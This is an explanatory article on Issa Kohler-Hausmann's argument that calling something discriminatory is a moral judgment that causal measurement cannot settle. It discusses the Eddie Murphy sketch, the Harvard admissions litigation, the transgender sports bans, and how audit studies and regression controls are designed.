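# Issa Kohler-Hausmann on discrimination as a normative judgment, not a causal fact

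## The causal test of discrimination and why Kohler-Hausmann rejects it

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist at Yale, argues that calling an act discriminatory is a moral judgment, and that no measurement of the "effect of race" can replace that judgment. She rejects a definition that many courts and social scientists use without much comment. Under that definition, a person suffers racial discrimination if the outcome would have been different had that person been of another race and nothing else had changed. She calls this the counterfactual causal model, shortened here to "the causal test."

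Yale Law School lists Kohler-Hausmann as Professor of Law and Associate Professor of Sociology. Much of her research concerns policing and the criminal courts. Brooklyn Law School's *Center for Criminal Justice Hosts Issa Kohler-Hausmann for Discussion of Her Book* (2018) is about *Misdemeanorland*, which describes how New York's lower courts keep people under surveillance, often without deciding their cases or formally punishing them. She first made her argument about discrimination in a blog post on misdemeanor arrests, *Detecting Discrimination In Policing* (2015). She developed it fully in a law review article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), and returned to it with Lily Hu, a philosopher at Yale, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024). When she and Elise Sugarman published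 *Why equal protection can't be settled by biology and statistics* (2026), an essay on bans on transgender girls in girls' sports, she was co-directing Yale's Civil Rights Advocacy Clinic and writing a book on how law and social science measure discrimination.

### What the test measures

*Measuring Racial Discrimination*, a 2004 National Research Council report that Kohler-Hausmann cites, endorses the causal test and tells researchers to work out what would have happened to a nonwhite person had that person been white. The report borrows an illustration from Dr. Seuss, whose Sneetches have every social advantage if they have a star on them and none if they don't. Researchers could measure the star's effect by stamping one on a Sneetch and seeing what changes. They can't assign a race to a person this way, so they have to use second-best methods.

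Statisticians write the idea down as follows. Take a unit u, which may be a person, a firm or a neighbourhood. Let t stand for some treatment, c for its absence, and Y for the outcome of interest. Then Yt(u) is the outcome u would have with the treatment, Yc(u) is the outcome u would have without it, and the causal effect of the treatment on u is the difference:

Yt(u) − Yc(u)

Both terms belong to the same unit on the same occasion. A unit either receives the treatment or does not, so an observer can see only one of the two values. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers address it by comparing averages over many units. They either assign the treatment at random or assemble treated and untreated groups that are similar in everything else that affects the outcome.

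Kohler-Hausmann's running example is "White Like Me", a comedy sketch from December 1984 (*Murphy created lasting memory on 'SNL'*, The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2022). Eddie Murphy, a black comedian, puts on white make-up and goes about New York as "Mr. White". The sketch reverses a real experiment by John Howard Griffin, a white journalist who took a drug to darken his skin and published the results in 1961 as *Black Like Me* (Vincenty, *Eddie Murphy's "White Like Me" SNL Sketch Parodies a Real Book*). In one scene, Murphy tries to pay for a newspaper, and the man behind the counter tells him to just take it.

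To complete the experiment, Kohler-Hausmann describes a second visit, in which Murphy goes in without the make-up but with the same clothes, speech and manner, and has to pay. Let Y be 1 if the customer pays and 0 if he does not, and let the treatment be whiteness. Then Yt(u) is 0 and Yc(u) is 1, so the effect is −1, and being white saves Murphy the price of a newspaper. The two visits take place at different times, so even this comparison only approximates the formula. According to the causal test, this effect is enough to establish racial discrimination.

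Under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, someone who challenges a rule that does not mention race must generally show that the rule had a discriminatory effect and that its makers had a discriminatory intent. As Kohler-Hausmann points out, this is circular because it defines discrimination using the word "discriminatory". Courts like the causal test because it seems to avoid this circularity and because judges who use it don't have to say anything about justice.

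### The trouble with race as a treatment

Many of the statisticians who developed the formula deny that it can apply to race at all. Their slogan, which goes back to Holland and Donald Rubin, is "no causation without manipulation". In this framework, a cause is something that one could in principle do to a unit. A researcher can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but cannot assign Murphy a race as he walks into a shop, so on this view it is meaningless to ask whether his race caused him to get a free newspaper.

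A second difficulty concerns timing. Suppose Murphy's race is a treatment he received at birth. It then affects his schooling, income, speech and sense of humour, which all come later. A researcher who compares him only with white men of the same schooling and income therefore removes part of the effect she meant to measure. Kohler-Hausmann compares this problem to that of finding out how Washington's Metro ridership would have differed on 20 January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated instead of Donald Trump, since a different inauguration would have required the preceding months to be different too.

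Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, rejects the slogan. He argues that the formula requires only that a unit could have been otherwise, whether or not anyone could run an experiment to make it so. He also describes an experiment that would manipulate race. Thirty days after conception, scientists would assign embryos' biological traits by genetic engineering and their surroundings by swapping the embryos between mothers. This would be monstrous and presumably beyond present technology, but it involves no contradiction. The thought experiment may well rescue the claim that race is a cause, but it helps the causal test much less. The test requires two customers who differ only in race when they reach the counter, and the person this experiment produces has led a different life from the start.

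Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed a repair that many researchers have since adopted. The unit becomes the decision-maker, and the treatment becomes the candidate's race as the decision-maker perceives it, rather than the candidate's actual race. In the sketch, u is now the shopkeeper, t is seeing a white customer, and c is seeing a black one. Make-up can change the race the shopkeeper perceives, even though it could not change Murphy's race.

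The repair also specifies when the treatment occurs. Greiner's *Timing Is Everything* places it at the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Whatever Murphy brings into the shop, such as his education or his suit, is already settled by then, so a researcher may hold it constant. What the shopkeeper notices later may itself be affected by the treatment. A customer's manner at the counter, for example, may reflect how the shopkeeper greeted him, and holding it constant would then hide part of the effect.

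Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that this repair requires being willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for whatever happened before the encounter. If black customers have less money because of a century of segregation, that falls outside an inquiry into the shopkeeper's conduct. Many people will agree that a defendant should answer for his own conduct and not for American history. Kohler-Hausmann recognises the appeal of that view and grants that the repair resolves both of the statisticians' worries, but she denies that it yields a definition of discrimination.

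### Identical except for race

Kohler-Hausmann's objection concerns what race would have to be for the experiment to isolate it, not the practical difficulty of changing someone's race. She starts from social constructivism about race, the view that social practices and meanings, not biology, make the racial categories. On this account, slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregated housing and schooling turned certain physical features into signs of a person's standing. The categories are real even though history produced them, but "black" names a position in a system of social relations rather than a pigment. People have learned to recognise that position by pigment, among other signs. Kohler-Hausmann notes that most academics say they accept this view.

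The repaired test requires the shopkeeper to perceive the same customer first as white and then as black, with no other change in what he perceives. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this is impossible for anyone who knows what the categories mean, because a customer's race affects how people read everything else about him. In another scene from the sketch, for example, Mr. White asks a bank for $50,000 with no collateral, credit or identification, and the banker more or less gives it to him. The banker treats the missing papers as a formality because the applicant is white, and the satire depends on the audience knowing how he would interpret the same missing papers if the applicant were black.

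Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of being Germany as opposed to Uruguay. The researcher would have to strip away history, institutions, language and culture as confounding factors, which would leave nothing to compare. One can still explain a great deal about a country by its being Germany, but that explanation refers to the things the researcher was trying to remove.

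Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that a more careful experiment would not be enough. In their example, a prosecutor reads a file and decides whether to bring charges. The researcher varies the race that the prosecutor perceives and wants to hold the arrested person's criminal record and economic position constant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find it implausible that perceiving someone as black involves no beliefs about such things. If it does involve them, those beliefs are part of the treatment, and a researcher who eliminates their influence is no longer measuring the whole effect of perceived race. She may want to eliminate it anyway because she thinks that a prosecutor may properly take a criminal record into account. That is a respectable reason, but it rests on a view about what prosecutors owe people, which cannot be derived from the formula.

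New York's police precincts present the same problem on a larger scale. In her 2015 post, Kohler-Hausmann used the precinct as the unit and the share of black or Hispanic residents as the treatment. The rate of violent felony complaints was 2.6 times as high in precincts that were at least 75 percent black or Hispanic as in precincts that were at least 75 percent white. None of the heavily white precincts reached the average rate of the heavily black or Hispanic ones, so a statistician who adjusts for the difference has no white precinct to compare with the typical black or Hispanic one. Even if the adjustment makes the racial disparity in arrests disappear, the court still has to decide whether the police may act on conditions that, according to Kohler-Hausmann, the state helped create.

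### Freckles

An experimenter might still give the black candidate and the white candidate the same credentials, then add whatever information it takes to stop the decision-maker from reading those credentials differently. Kohler-Hausmann argues that the candidates would then differ only in skin colour, and the decision-maker would in effect have been told that nothing people associate with that colour is true in this case. A decision-maker who still prefers one candidate is reacting to a physical mark, which he dislikes as someone else might dislike freckles.

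An employer's dislike of freckles may be unkind and is certainly foolish, but it is no reason to amend a constitution. Kohler-Hausmann points out that American courts would uphold a law classifying people by whether they had bunions if the state could give a minimally sensible reason for it, while they apply their strictest scrutiny to racial classifications. If race were just another bodily mark, this difference would be inexplicable. Explaining it requires mentioning exclusion, poverty, prejudice and political weakness, all of which the ideal experiment removes. The same problem faces anyone who avoids the earlier steps of the argument by holding that race is a biological fact. They can easily state the causal test, but they cannot explain why the law should care about the result.

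Hu drew out the consequence in *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019). A well-known experiment sent employers identical résumés under names such as Greg and Jamal. If preferring Greg is wrong simply because a name has no bearing on the job, then an experiment with Katie and Claire would do just as well. It might even be more interesting, since a consistent preference for Katies would be strange. Researchers chose Greg and Jamal because they knew what those names stand for in the United States.

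This part of the argument is less secure than it looks, because the reason for a rule can differ from the test for whether someone broke it. Speed limits exist because people die in crashes, but police enforce them by measuring speed. A legislature might likewise forbid employers to act on skin colour because of everything that skin colour has come to mean, but ask courts to decide only whether an employer acted on it. The freckles example does little to answer this objection. Kohler-Hausmann has a better answer in the example of the prosecutor's file. Police can measure speed without making judgments about road safety, but the researcher cannot measure discrimination until someone has settled which differences between people the prosecutor may act on.

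Kohler-Hausmann does not dispute that, in the sketch, the same man in the same clothes pays for his newspaper when he is black and not when he is white. But a true counterfactual of this kind does not always settle whether there was discrimination. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions that later led the Supreme Court to end affirmative action, the plaintiffs' expert calculated that a certain Asian-American applicant with a 25 percent chance of admission would have had a chance of more than 95 percent as an African-American. Kohler-Hausmann grants, for the sake of argument, that race affects the chances of admission, but observes that this does not establish whether Harvard committed a discriminatory wrong.

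Hardly anyone hesitates to call the shopkeeper's act discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this is because people already know what being white and being black mean in America, and already object to it. She considers discrimination a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an act, and the shopkeeper's act falls under it because of the social meanings he relies on when he refuses payment. If he had instead given free newspapers to everyone with freckles, the subtraction would still have given −1 and customers without freckles would still have had to pay, but he would not have been relying on those social meanings.

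## How to judge whether a practice discriminates

If the shopkeeper discriminates because of the social meanings he relies on, anyone who accuses him has to know what those meanings are and why it is wrong to act on them. Kohler-Hausmann builds both requirements into her definition. Discrimination, she proposes, is an action or practice that "acts on or reproduces an aspect of the category" and does so in a morally objectionable way. The category may be race, sex or any other grouping by which a society ranks its members. She does not turn the definition into a checklist, but it implies an order of work:

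1. Say what the category consists of in this society, including the institutions, relations and beliefs that keep it going.
2. Say what decision-makers in this area of life owe people, given that the category is what it is.
3. Ask whether the act relies on the category, or helps to reproduce it, in a way that breaches that obligation.

Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of an employer who dismisses a pregnant woman. He says he has nothing against pregnancy and objects only to the physical accommodations she needs to do her job. But needing accommodations is part of what pregnancy consists of, so when he acts on that need, he acts on the category of pregnancy. Calling the dismissal discriminatory also requires the judgment that employers owe pregnant workers such accommodations. An employer who thinks he owes them only what he gives everyone else will reject that judgment, even if he and his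 critics agree entirely about what caused the dismissal.

### Broken glass and purple capes

Two ideas from philosophy support the definition. The first is Bernard Williams's notion of a thick ethical concept, which describes an act as well as evaluating it. "Cowardly" is thick, unlike the thin term "bad", because it means that someone gave way to fear when he should have stood firm. Nobody can apply the word without knowing what the situation demanded. For Kohler-Hausmann, "discriminatory" likewise describes a particular way of being bad, which only someone who knows the society can recognise.

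The other idea is constitutive explanation, which accounts for what a thing does by what it consists of. Suppose a spoon strikes a wine glass and the glass breaks. One explanation is the blow, without which the glass would have stayed whole. Another is the molecular structure that makes glass fragile, since a steel cup would have survived the same blow. The second explanation is constitutive, and Kohler-Hausmann thinks "because of race" calls for this kind. When a white driver says he escaped a speeding ticket because he is white, he is describing what being white consists of in America, which includes being presumed law-abiding and deserving of leniency. If he adds that this was discriminatory, he is also condemning the officer for acting on that presumption.

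The glass example doesn't support Kohler-Hausmann's argument as fully as she needs. The glass broke both because it was fragile and because something hit it. Likewise, the driver's claim would be false if the officer had let everybody off that morning. Evidence about what would have happened to a black driver therefore still matters, even if it cannot establish the wrong by itself.

Kohler-Hausmann invents an island to show what such evidence leaves out. Its people are either Royals or non-Royals. Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks. They also hold the best jobs and decide what counts as good taste. When a Royal comes along the pavement, non-Royals step into the road. A visiting anthropologist could take away one Royal's cape and stick and find that people no longer made way for him. She would learn that capes and sticks make a difference, but she might still think the islanders were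 simply making room for people with sticks. She also wouldn't understand why the island's politicians were arguing over a bill to make everyone stay on the pavement.

Once she knows how the island works, she can describe stepping aside as respectful obedience or as debasement. The facts about Royals are the same under both descriptions. To choose between them, she must decide whether anyone owes it to Royals to step aside, which is the second step of the procedure.

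### Equal in which respect?

People who agree that the state should treat everyone equally may still disagree about every actual policy. Kohler-Hausmann illustrates this with taxes in *What Did SFFA Ban?* (2024). Suppose one resident earns $20,000 a year, another earns $200,000, and each pays a head tax of $1,000. The tax takes 5 percent of the first income and 0.5 percent of the second. A flat tax of 5 percent would equalise the shares, but the residents would then pay $1,000 and $10,000. Supporters of either tax can call it equal treatment. Anyone defending the head tax has to explain why equal dollars are the right kind of equality between people whose incomes differ tenfold.

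One can avoid giving that explanation by denying that incomes differ, or by admitting that they differ but denying that this gives anyone a claim to equal treatment on the basis of income. Either way, one loses the right to object to any tax as unequal treatment on the basis of income, even a tax that only the poor pay. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race works in the same way. Someone who says that a university has denied equal protection on the basis of race has already accepted that racial differences create some obligation, and must then say what that obligation is.

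### Harvard's applicants

Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), the group that sued Harvard, relied almost entirely on statistics. Its expert, Peter Arcidiacono, used a model to estimate that an Asian-American man with a 25 percent chance of admission would have a 36 percent chance if he were white, 77 percent if he were Hispanic, and 95 percent if he were African-American.

Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's the Point of Parity?*, says she has no idea what changing only this man's race could mean, but she accepts that the figures have a clear statistical meaning: people with the same recorded credentials had different chances depending on their group. To get from there to discrimination, SFFA needed a principle that she calls conditional statistical parity. Let A = 1 stand for admission, X for an applicant's credentials and G for the group, with b and w as two groups. Parity holds when

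P(A = 1 | X = x, G = b) = P(A = 1 | X = x, G = w)

so that applicants with equal credentials have equal chances.

She tests the principle on applicants whom Harvard's staff classed as economically disadvantaged. In her simplified example, 20,000 people compete for 2,000 places, and the 2,000 with the best academic records include 129 disadvantaged applicants. If Harvard would otherwise admit exactly those 2,000 but wants one more disadvantaged student, it has to take that student from the other 18,000 and turn away a better-off applicant with a top record. This single admission breaks parity in both groups. Among applicants with top records, the disadvantaged are now certain of a place, while the better-off each have a 1,870 in 1,871 chance. Among the rest, only disadvantaged applicants have any chance.

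The same will happen at any college that seeks more students from a group with weaker average credentials. Kohler-Hausmann argues that disadvantaged applicants' weaker records are no coincidence, because having worse schools and no private tutors is part of what it is to be disadvantaged. She thinks this is also true of race in America. When she scales Harvard's figures to 20,000 applicants, the top academic tenth contains 15 African-Americans and 54 Hispanics. Someone who insists on parity must explain why Harvard owes applicants the same odds of admission when they had unequal opportunities to build a record.

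Some of Harvard's critics also need a test that, unlike parity, can distinguish between racial gaps. Harvard's staff gave each applicant a "personal" rating for qualities such as courage and kindness. Among applicants in the top academic tenth, 47 percent of African-Americans, 30 percent of whites and 22 percent of Asian-Americans received a high rating. A critic might suspect that the gap between whites and Asian-Americans comes from a stereotype, but think that the higher ratings for African-Americans serve a defensible aim. A court that equates discrimination with a failure of parity cannot treat those gaps differently. Kohler-Hausmann says it would be surprising if Harvard's staff did not hold stereotypes about Asian applicants. Under her approach, a court can ask whether they acted on those stereotypes and need not condemn affirmative action as well.

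### What the Supreme Court banned

In 2023 the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unconstitutional. It still allowed universities to consider an applicant's own account of how race had affected his or her life. Kohler-Hausmann argues that the majority never defined what it was banning, and she tests four readings of "based on race".

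On the strictest reading, admissions officers act on race whenever they know or believe something about an applicant's race. This reading would rule out most interviews and many essays, and even SFFA did not ask for that.

On a second reading, admissions officers may not count race among their reasons. SFFA's lawyers distinguished between rewarding race itself, as when an applicant ticks a box, and considering race as the context of an experience. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that officers ever reward race itself, since an officer who favours a group is thinking about more than complexion. She imagines two applicants with the same top scores, both children of immigrants, one white and one Asian. If the officer chooses the Asian applicant, he may have given a bonus for race, or he may have thought that discrimination made those scores harder to achieve. Economists who supported SFFA told the Court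 that they knew of no sound statistical method for telling the two apart.

Admissions officers would need background knowledge about race even if they could draw only the racial inferences that applicants invite. Suppose one applicant writes about black pride and another about white pride. SFFA wanted "equal credit" for such statements, and an officer has to decide whether these two are equal. To do so, she has to use what she knows about race in America, most of which neither applicant has spelled out.

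The last reading extends the ban to the choice of admissions policy, such as how much weight to give test scores. This raises what Kohler-Hausmann calls the lumping and splitting problem. If a rule forbade universities to select for family wealth, would it also forbid them to select students whose parents had donated museums? The two aims are distinct, but they overlap so much that someone has to decide whether to lump them together, and justify the decision. When Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked whether a preference for descendants of slaves would be race-neutral, SFFA's lawyer found the question very difficult because descent from slaves is highly correlated with race. Kohler-Hausmann observes that when black and Hispanic plaintiffs have sued the police, courts have treated acting on something correlated with race as different from acting on race.

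She calls the other difficulty benchmarking. A "preference" is a departure from some normal way of treating people. The University of North Carolina charges state residents about $9,000 a year and everyone else $39,000, which favours residents or penalises outsiders depending on which price one considers normal. Similarly, an admissions officer who believes that poverty lowers test scores cannot obey an order to ignore poverty until someone tells her how to read the scores instead. The officer might read every score as if the applicant were well-off. The experts on both sides did something similar with race when they simulated "race-neutral" admissions by treating every applicant as white, and that choice also needs a defence.

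A supporter of colour-blind admissions can argue that admissions officers should take scores at face value because officials who weigh race do more harm than good. Kohler-Hausmann's argument leaves room for this position, since it is a view about what universities owe people in a society divided by race. Her argument is a stronger objection to Justice Clarence Thomas's statement that race is irrelevant under the Constitution. The majority called considering race "perilous", but if race mattered as little as bunions, considering it would merely be silly. Thomas can avoid the contradiction by saying that race ought to be irrelevant because it matters so much in fact, but that is a moral position, and he would have to argue for it.

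### Girls' teams

The bans on transgender girls in girls' sports raise the same problem about sex. Two transgender athletes who had received medical treatment while young challenged such bans in Idaho and West Virginia. As Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman describe the case, both sides accepted that a law sorting people by sex must be "substantially related" to an important government interest, and both tried to use biology and statistics to settle whether the bans met that test. The states said that males are in general bigger, faster and stronger. The athletes replied that early treatment had left them without the usual male advantage.

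Each side could see what the other's argument would permit. If an accurate average were enough to justify separating the sexes, a state could separate boys and girls in mathematics whenever their average scores differed. If individual ability were what mattered, boys with little athletic ability could demand places on girls' teams. Nobody proposed sorting athletes by measured ability, although that would have been the direct way to match them. Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman conclude that the states valued girls' teams for the sake of girls as a social category, and that the dispute was over how that category should work. They predicted that the Court would declare a winner without giving coherent reasons.

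On 30 June 2026 the Court upheld the bans by six votes to three, in an opinion by Kavanaugh, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court upholds state bans on transgender girls in girls' sports* (2026). Sherman and Whitehurst (2026), in *Supreme Court upholds state laws banning transgender girls and women*, report that the bans violate neither the Constitution nor Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, and that the outcome does not settle the lawsuits against states that let transgender girls compete. The majority pointed to "inherent physical differences" between girls and boys, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court backs state transgender athlete bans* (2026). That phrase alone does not prove the prediction right, since a court can combine physical facts with a principle about fair competition. But the court would need that principle to explain why physical differences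 justify separate teams when a difference in test scores would not justify separate mathematics classes.

### Is the definition circular or empty?

Kohler-Hausmann's definition of discrimination is not circular, although a critic could say it has the same flaw she finds in the courts' definition because it relies on the words "morally objectionable". Defining murder as unjustified killing is not circular, because one can say what justifies a killing without mentioning murder. Similarly, one can say what an employer owes a pregnant worker without using the word "discrimination".

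The problem is that Kohler-Hausmann describes the social theory and the moral theory as "black boxes" and fills in neither. A supporter of affirmative action can fill them with the history of segregation and a duty to undo its effects. An opponent can say that racial categories survive because officials keep sorting people by race, and that the state therefore has a duty to everyone to stop. Both have followed the procedure, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether Harvard's affirmative action discriminates.

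Kohler-Hausmann concedes that her argument does not dictate what equal protection demands in college admissions, but it does rule out some combinations of views. For example, SFFA cannot appeal to the special significance of race to obtain the strictest judicial scrutiny and then ignore that significance when working out what equality requires. The opponent in the previous paragraph avoids this inconsistency, so the constraint is weak. A judge who has to decide a case may reasonably want more guidance. Conditional parity seems to offer it, but only after someone has chosen which credentials to compare. A judge who follows Kohler-Hausmann would at least have to defend such choices in the written opinion.

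### Describing first and judging afterwards

Philosophers such as Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Benjamin Eidelson prefer to define discrimination in a way that leaves open whether it is wrong. Roughly, someone discriminates if he treats people differently and their membership of a social group helps explain why. This definition has the advantage that supporters of affirmative action can admit that it is discrimination and argue that it is justified. Under Kohler-Hausmann's definition, they have to deny that it is discrimination, which can make a moral disagreement look like a disagreement about what a word means.

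Kohler-Hausmann draws a similar distinction when she discusses the Harvard ruling. She separates acting on the basis of race from unlawful discrimination, and compares them to killing and murder. Against the descriptive view, she argues that moral judgments already enter when people decide what counts as acting on the basis of race. This is convincing for the officer with two files, whose choice looks like a racial bonus or a fair reading of the scores depending on which inferences one thinks he is allowed to draw. It is less convincing for a landlord who advertises for white tenants only, because everyone can see that he acts on race without first discussing what landlords owe people.

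Hu (2026) also rejects the assumption that scientists can detect and measure discrimination while leaving its moral analysis to others. In *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*, a draft she calls very rough, she argues that a causal analysis of racial discrimination cannot begin without moral premises about race and racial inequality.

In *Wrongful discrimination*, Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024) tested whether the ordinary word carries a judgment. They first looked at the adjectives that news articles join to "discriminatory" with "and". On a scale from −1 for strongly negative to +1 for strongly positive, the 20 most frequent averaged −0.512, compared with 0.109 for those joined to "selective". They also found in older texts that the word has changed. Early nineteenth-century writers praised "nice discrimination", meaning good judgment. "Unjust discrimination"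 became common from the 1860s and declined from the 1930s. The researchers take the decline as a sign that "unjust" had become redundant.

They then asked 1,019 English speakers to rate sentences such as "The corporation's policy is discriminatory but it is not morally wrong" from 1 (definitely not a contradiction) to 9 (definitely a contradiction). If "discriminatory" is purely descriptive, the sentence should not sound contradictory. Some participants read about a policy and others about a person's behaviour. The speaker denied either that it was morally wrong or that they were saying anything negative about it. Other participants saw "differential", "preferential" or "selective" in place of "discriminatory".

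| What the speaker calls discriminatory | What the speaker then denies | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | That it is morally wrong | 6.02 |
| A policy | Saying anything negative | 6.19 |
| Behaviour | That it is morally wrong | 5.05 |
| Behaviour | Saying anything negative | 5.69 |

The other three words always averaged below 4.6, so "discriminatory" clearly differs from them. But its rating of 5.05 was not significantly above the midpoint of 5, and the answers varied more than random picks would have, which suggests that participants were split. Willemsen and colleagues conclude, partly from a further experiment, that the word is no longer used purely descriptively. These ratings support only the weaker claim that most speakers hear a criticism in the word and a fair number think one can withdraw it. They also don't show whether the criticism depends on the social meaning of a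 category, as Kohler-Hausmann believes.

### But-for tests in court

Courts already use a version of the causal test, known as the but-for test, and it seems to work, so lawyers may find all this unnecessary. Kohler-Hausmann cites the legal scholars Katie Eyer and Jessica Clarke as evidence of renewed enthusiasm for formal tests like this one. The strongest example in its favor is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates on the basis of sex. The majority imagined two employees attracted to men, one a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires only the man, he has lost his job because of his sex. Justices who disagreed about much else could accept this reasoning without agreeing on a theory of gender.

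Kohler-Hausmann answers that formal tests are incomplete rather than bad, because someone has to specify what to compare. She quotes an example from an article she wrote with the philosopher Robin Dembroff, in which a driver causes harm while going 65 miles an hour. To ask what would have happened otherwise, one must know what the driver would have been doing instead, and the law settles this by how he ought to have driven. The same problem arises in *Bostock*. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that the two imagined employees differ in sexual orientation as well as sex. If one compares a gay man with a lesbian, an employer who fires both seems to treat the sexes alike. The majority replied that such an employer discriminates twice. The but-for test gives a different answer for each comparison, so it cannot show which comparison to use.

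An incomplete test can still be very useful once a court has completed it. After *Bostock*, a trial judge can rule for a worker whose employer fired him for being gay without reconsidering what sex is or what employers owe people. Kohler-Hausmann's procedure is most useful in disputes where no court has settled which comparison to make, or where the losing side has good reason to challenge the court's choice.

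## Designing and reading audit studies and statistical evidence

Researchers who supply evidence for these disputes also have to decide what to compare. Kohler-Hausmann calls audit studies important and valuable, accepts that regressions can support a charge of discrimination, and has written an expert report in a case about whom federal drug agents targeted. She disputes only what the results are evidence of. In her view, a researcher who compares black and white applicants has gathered support for a claim about how employers act on a racial category, but has not isolated the effect of race.

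### Which credentials to match

In an audit study, researchers present decision-makers with matched candidates who signal different groups. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman, for instance, sent testers to bargain for new cars. The testers were all between 28 and 32, had similar educations, wore similar "yuppie" clothes, drove similar rented cars and followed a script. A correspondence study does the same with written applications. Rose (2022) reports in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* that some economists considered the car study decisive, while others doubted that two testers could ever match in everything a salesman might notice. Kohler-Hausmann has a different worry, which applies even to identical written applications, because employers interpret credentials in light of race.

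Suppose a researcher wants to give a black and a white applicant equal schooling. If she lists a high-school diploma for each, an employer who knows that American cities have long neglected their black schools may think less of the black applicant's diploma. If she says that the black applicant went to a well-known, mostly white school, an employer may suspect that he got in through some kind of preference. If she lists an integrated school for both, both applicants will be unusual in a city with hardly any such schools, and the school may still teach its black and white pupils in separate classes.

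These are three different experiments. A researcher who thinks employers should take a diploma at face value will choose the plain diploma, because she wants the result to include any discount for black schools. If she thinks employers may fairly consider a school's quality, she will try to remove that discount by naming a school. Kohler-Hausmann doesn't object to either choice if the researcher defends it, which requires saying how schools differ and how employers may fairly treat the difference.

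For the correspondence study *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2021), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the biggest American employers. The applications answered about 11,000 advertisements for entry-level jobs, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). The researchers randomly varied the applicants' characteristics. Distinctively black names lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. An associate degree made no statistically significant difference, according to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes field experiments.

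To call the 2.1-point gap discrimination, one has to think that employers owe the same response to two people who send in the same application. Almost everyone thinks so, and Kohler-Hausmann believes this is why people find such studies compelling. But the premise can be disputed. An employer might say that he has nothing against black applicants, but that people with such names have on average been to worse schools and he cannot interview everybody. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Someone who thought employers were entitled to judge applicants by group averages could accept every figure in the study and still deny that it revealed any wrong.

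Choosing the names also takes social knowledge. Weinberger (2023) notes in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that the researchers in the earlier study with Greg and Jamal left out Maurice and Jerome because survey respondents did not take these for black names. Rose describes a similar difficulty with Bria and Tamika. Birth records list roughly 80 percent of the girls with either name as black, but close to 90 percent of survey respondents associated Tamika with being black and fewer than 30 percent did so for Bria. Brias' mothers are also nearly four times as likely as Tamikas' mothers to have been to college. A researcher who switches to Bria to avoid suggesting poverty may therefore also fail to suggest that the person is black.

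In one of Kohler-Hausmann's examples, a man and a woman apply for the same jobs with identical résumés, wearing identical skirts, and employers make the man fewer offers. Weinberger, a philosopher of science, calls this a faulty test because the experimenter should have changed the clothes along with the sex. Kohler-Hausmann thinks the result could be evidence of sex discrimination, because the employers reacted to what a skirt means on a man, and that meaning depends on what sex is in this society. Someone who believes that relaxing dress codes would make sex less of a source of inequality can say that employers owed the man the same offers. Someone who believes employers may expect conventional dress will disagree. Repeating the experiment with more applicants would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what employers owe applicants.

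### Which differences to control for

When researchers cannot run an experiment, they usually apply regression to records of real decisions to compare people who are alike in other respects. The characteristics they hold equal are called control variables, and the gap they report excludes differences due to them.

An example with invented figures shows what is at stake. Prosecutors in some city charge 58 percent of black arrestees and 42 percent of white ones. Let P be 1 for someone with a prior arrest, N be 1 for someone arrested in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and B be 1 for someone black. Each is otherwise 0, and the chance of a charge is

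0.30 + 0.20P + 0.20N + 0.02B

Sixty percent of the black arrestees have a prior arrest, and 70 percent were in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Both figures are 30 percent for white arrestees. If the two characteristics are unrelated within each group, prior arrests account for 6 points of the 16-point gap (0.20 × 30) and neighbourhood accounts for 8 (0.20 × 40).

| Controls | Remaining gap | What one must believe to call this gap the discrimination |
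|---|---|---|
| None | 16 points | Prosecutors owe both groups the same overall rate of charges |
| Prior arrests | 10 points | Prosecutors may act on an arrest record, however the police came to make the arrests |
| Prior arrests and neighbourhood | 2 points | Prosecutors may also charge people more readily because of where the police arrested them |

All three gaps are correct. The district attorney will presumably prefer the last one, and a defence lawyer who thinks the police patrol black neighbourhoods too heavily will not, but they don't disagree about the statistics.

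Rose shows the same shrinkage in real data on 1,905 young American workers. The wage gap between black and white workers was 0.248 log points, or roughly 25 percent. It fell to 0.202 with controls for sex, birth year and region, to 0.115 with education added, and to 0.047 with scores on an aptitude test added. Rose had recordings of the workers' voices, which listeners had classified by race. Without controls, the share of listeners who heard a black speaker was 28.4 percentage points higher for black workers than for white ones. With all the controls, that difference fell to 11.1 points, so the smaller wage gap does not by itself show that employers were mostly rewarding skills.

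The controls had therefore also made the black and white workers sound more alike. If employers judge race by speech, that alone should shrink the wage gap. Dividing the wage gap by the speech gap allows for this, and the resulting ratio falls by about half, whereas the wage gap itself falls by four-fifths. Rose does not claim that employers judge race by speech alone, so this is an illustration, not a corrected estimate. It does show that adding more controls may remove part of what a researcher is trying to measure.

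In American courts, lawyers argue about controls by arguing about who is "similarly situated", meaning alike in every respect held to matter for a decision. The Department of Justice lost such an argument when it sued the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, for discriminating against Latinos. Its expert analysed 20,059 forms that deputies had filled in after traffic stops, and estimated how being Latino affected a driver's chance of a warning, citation or arrest. He controlled for everything he could find on the forms. The judge wanted more controls, including how serious each driver's conduct was and how the driver had behaved towards the deputy, and in 2015 he ruled that the government had not proved its case.

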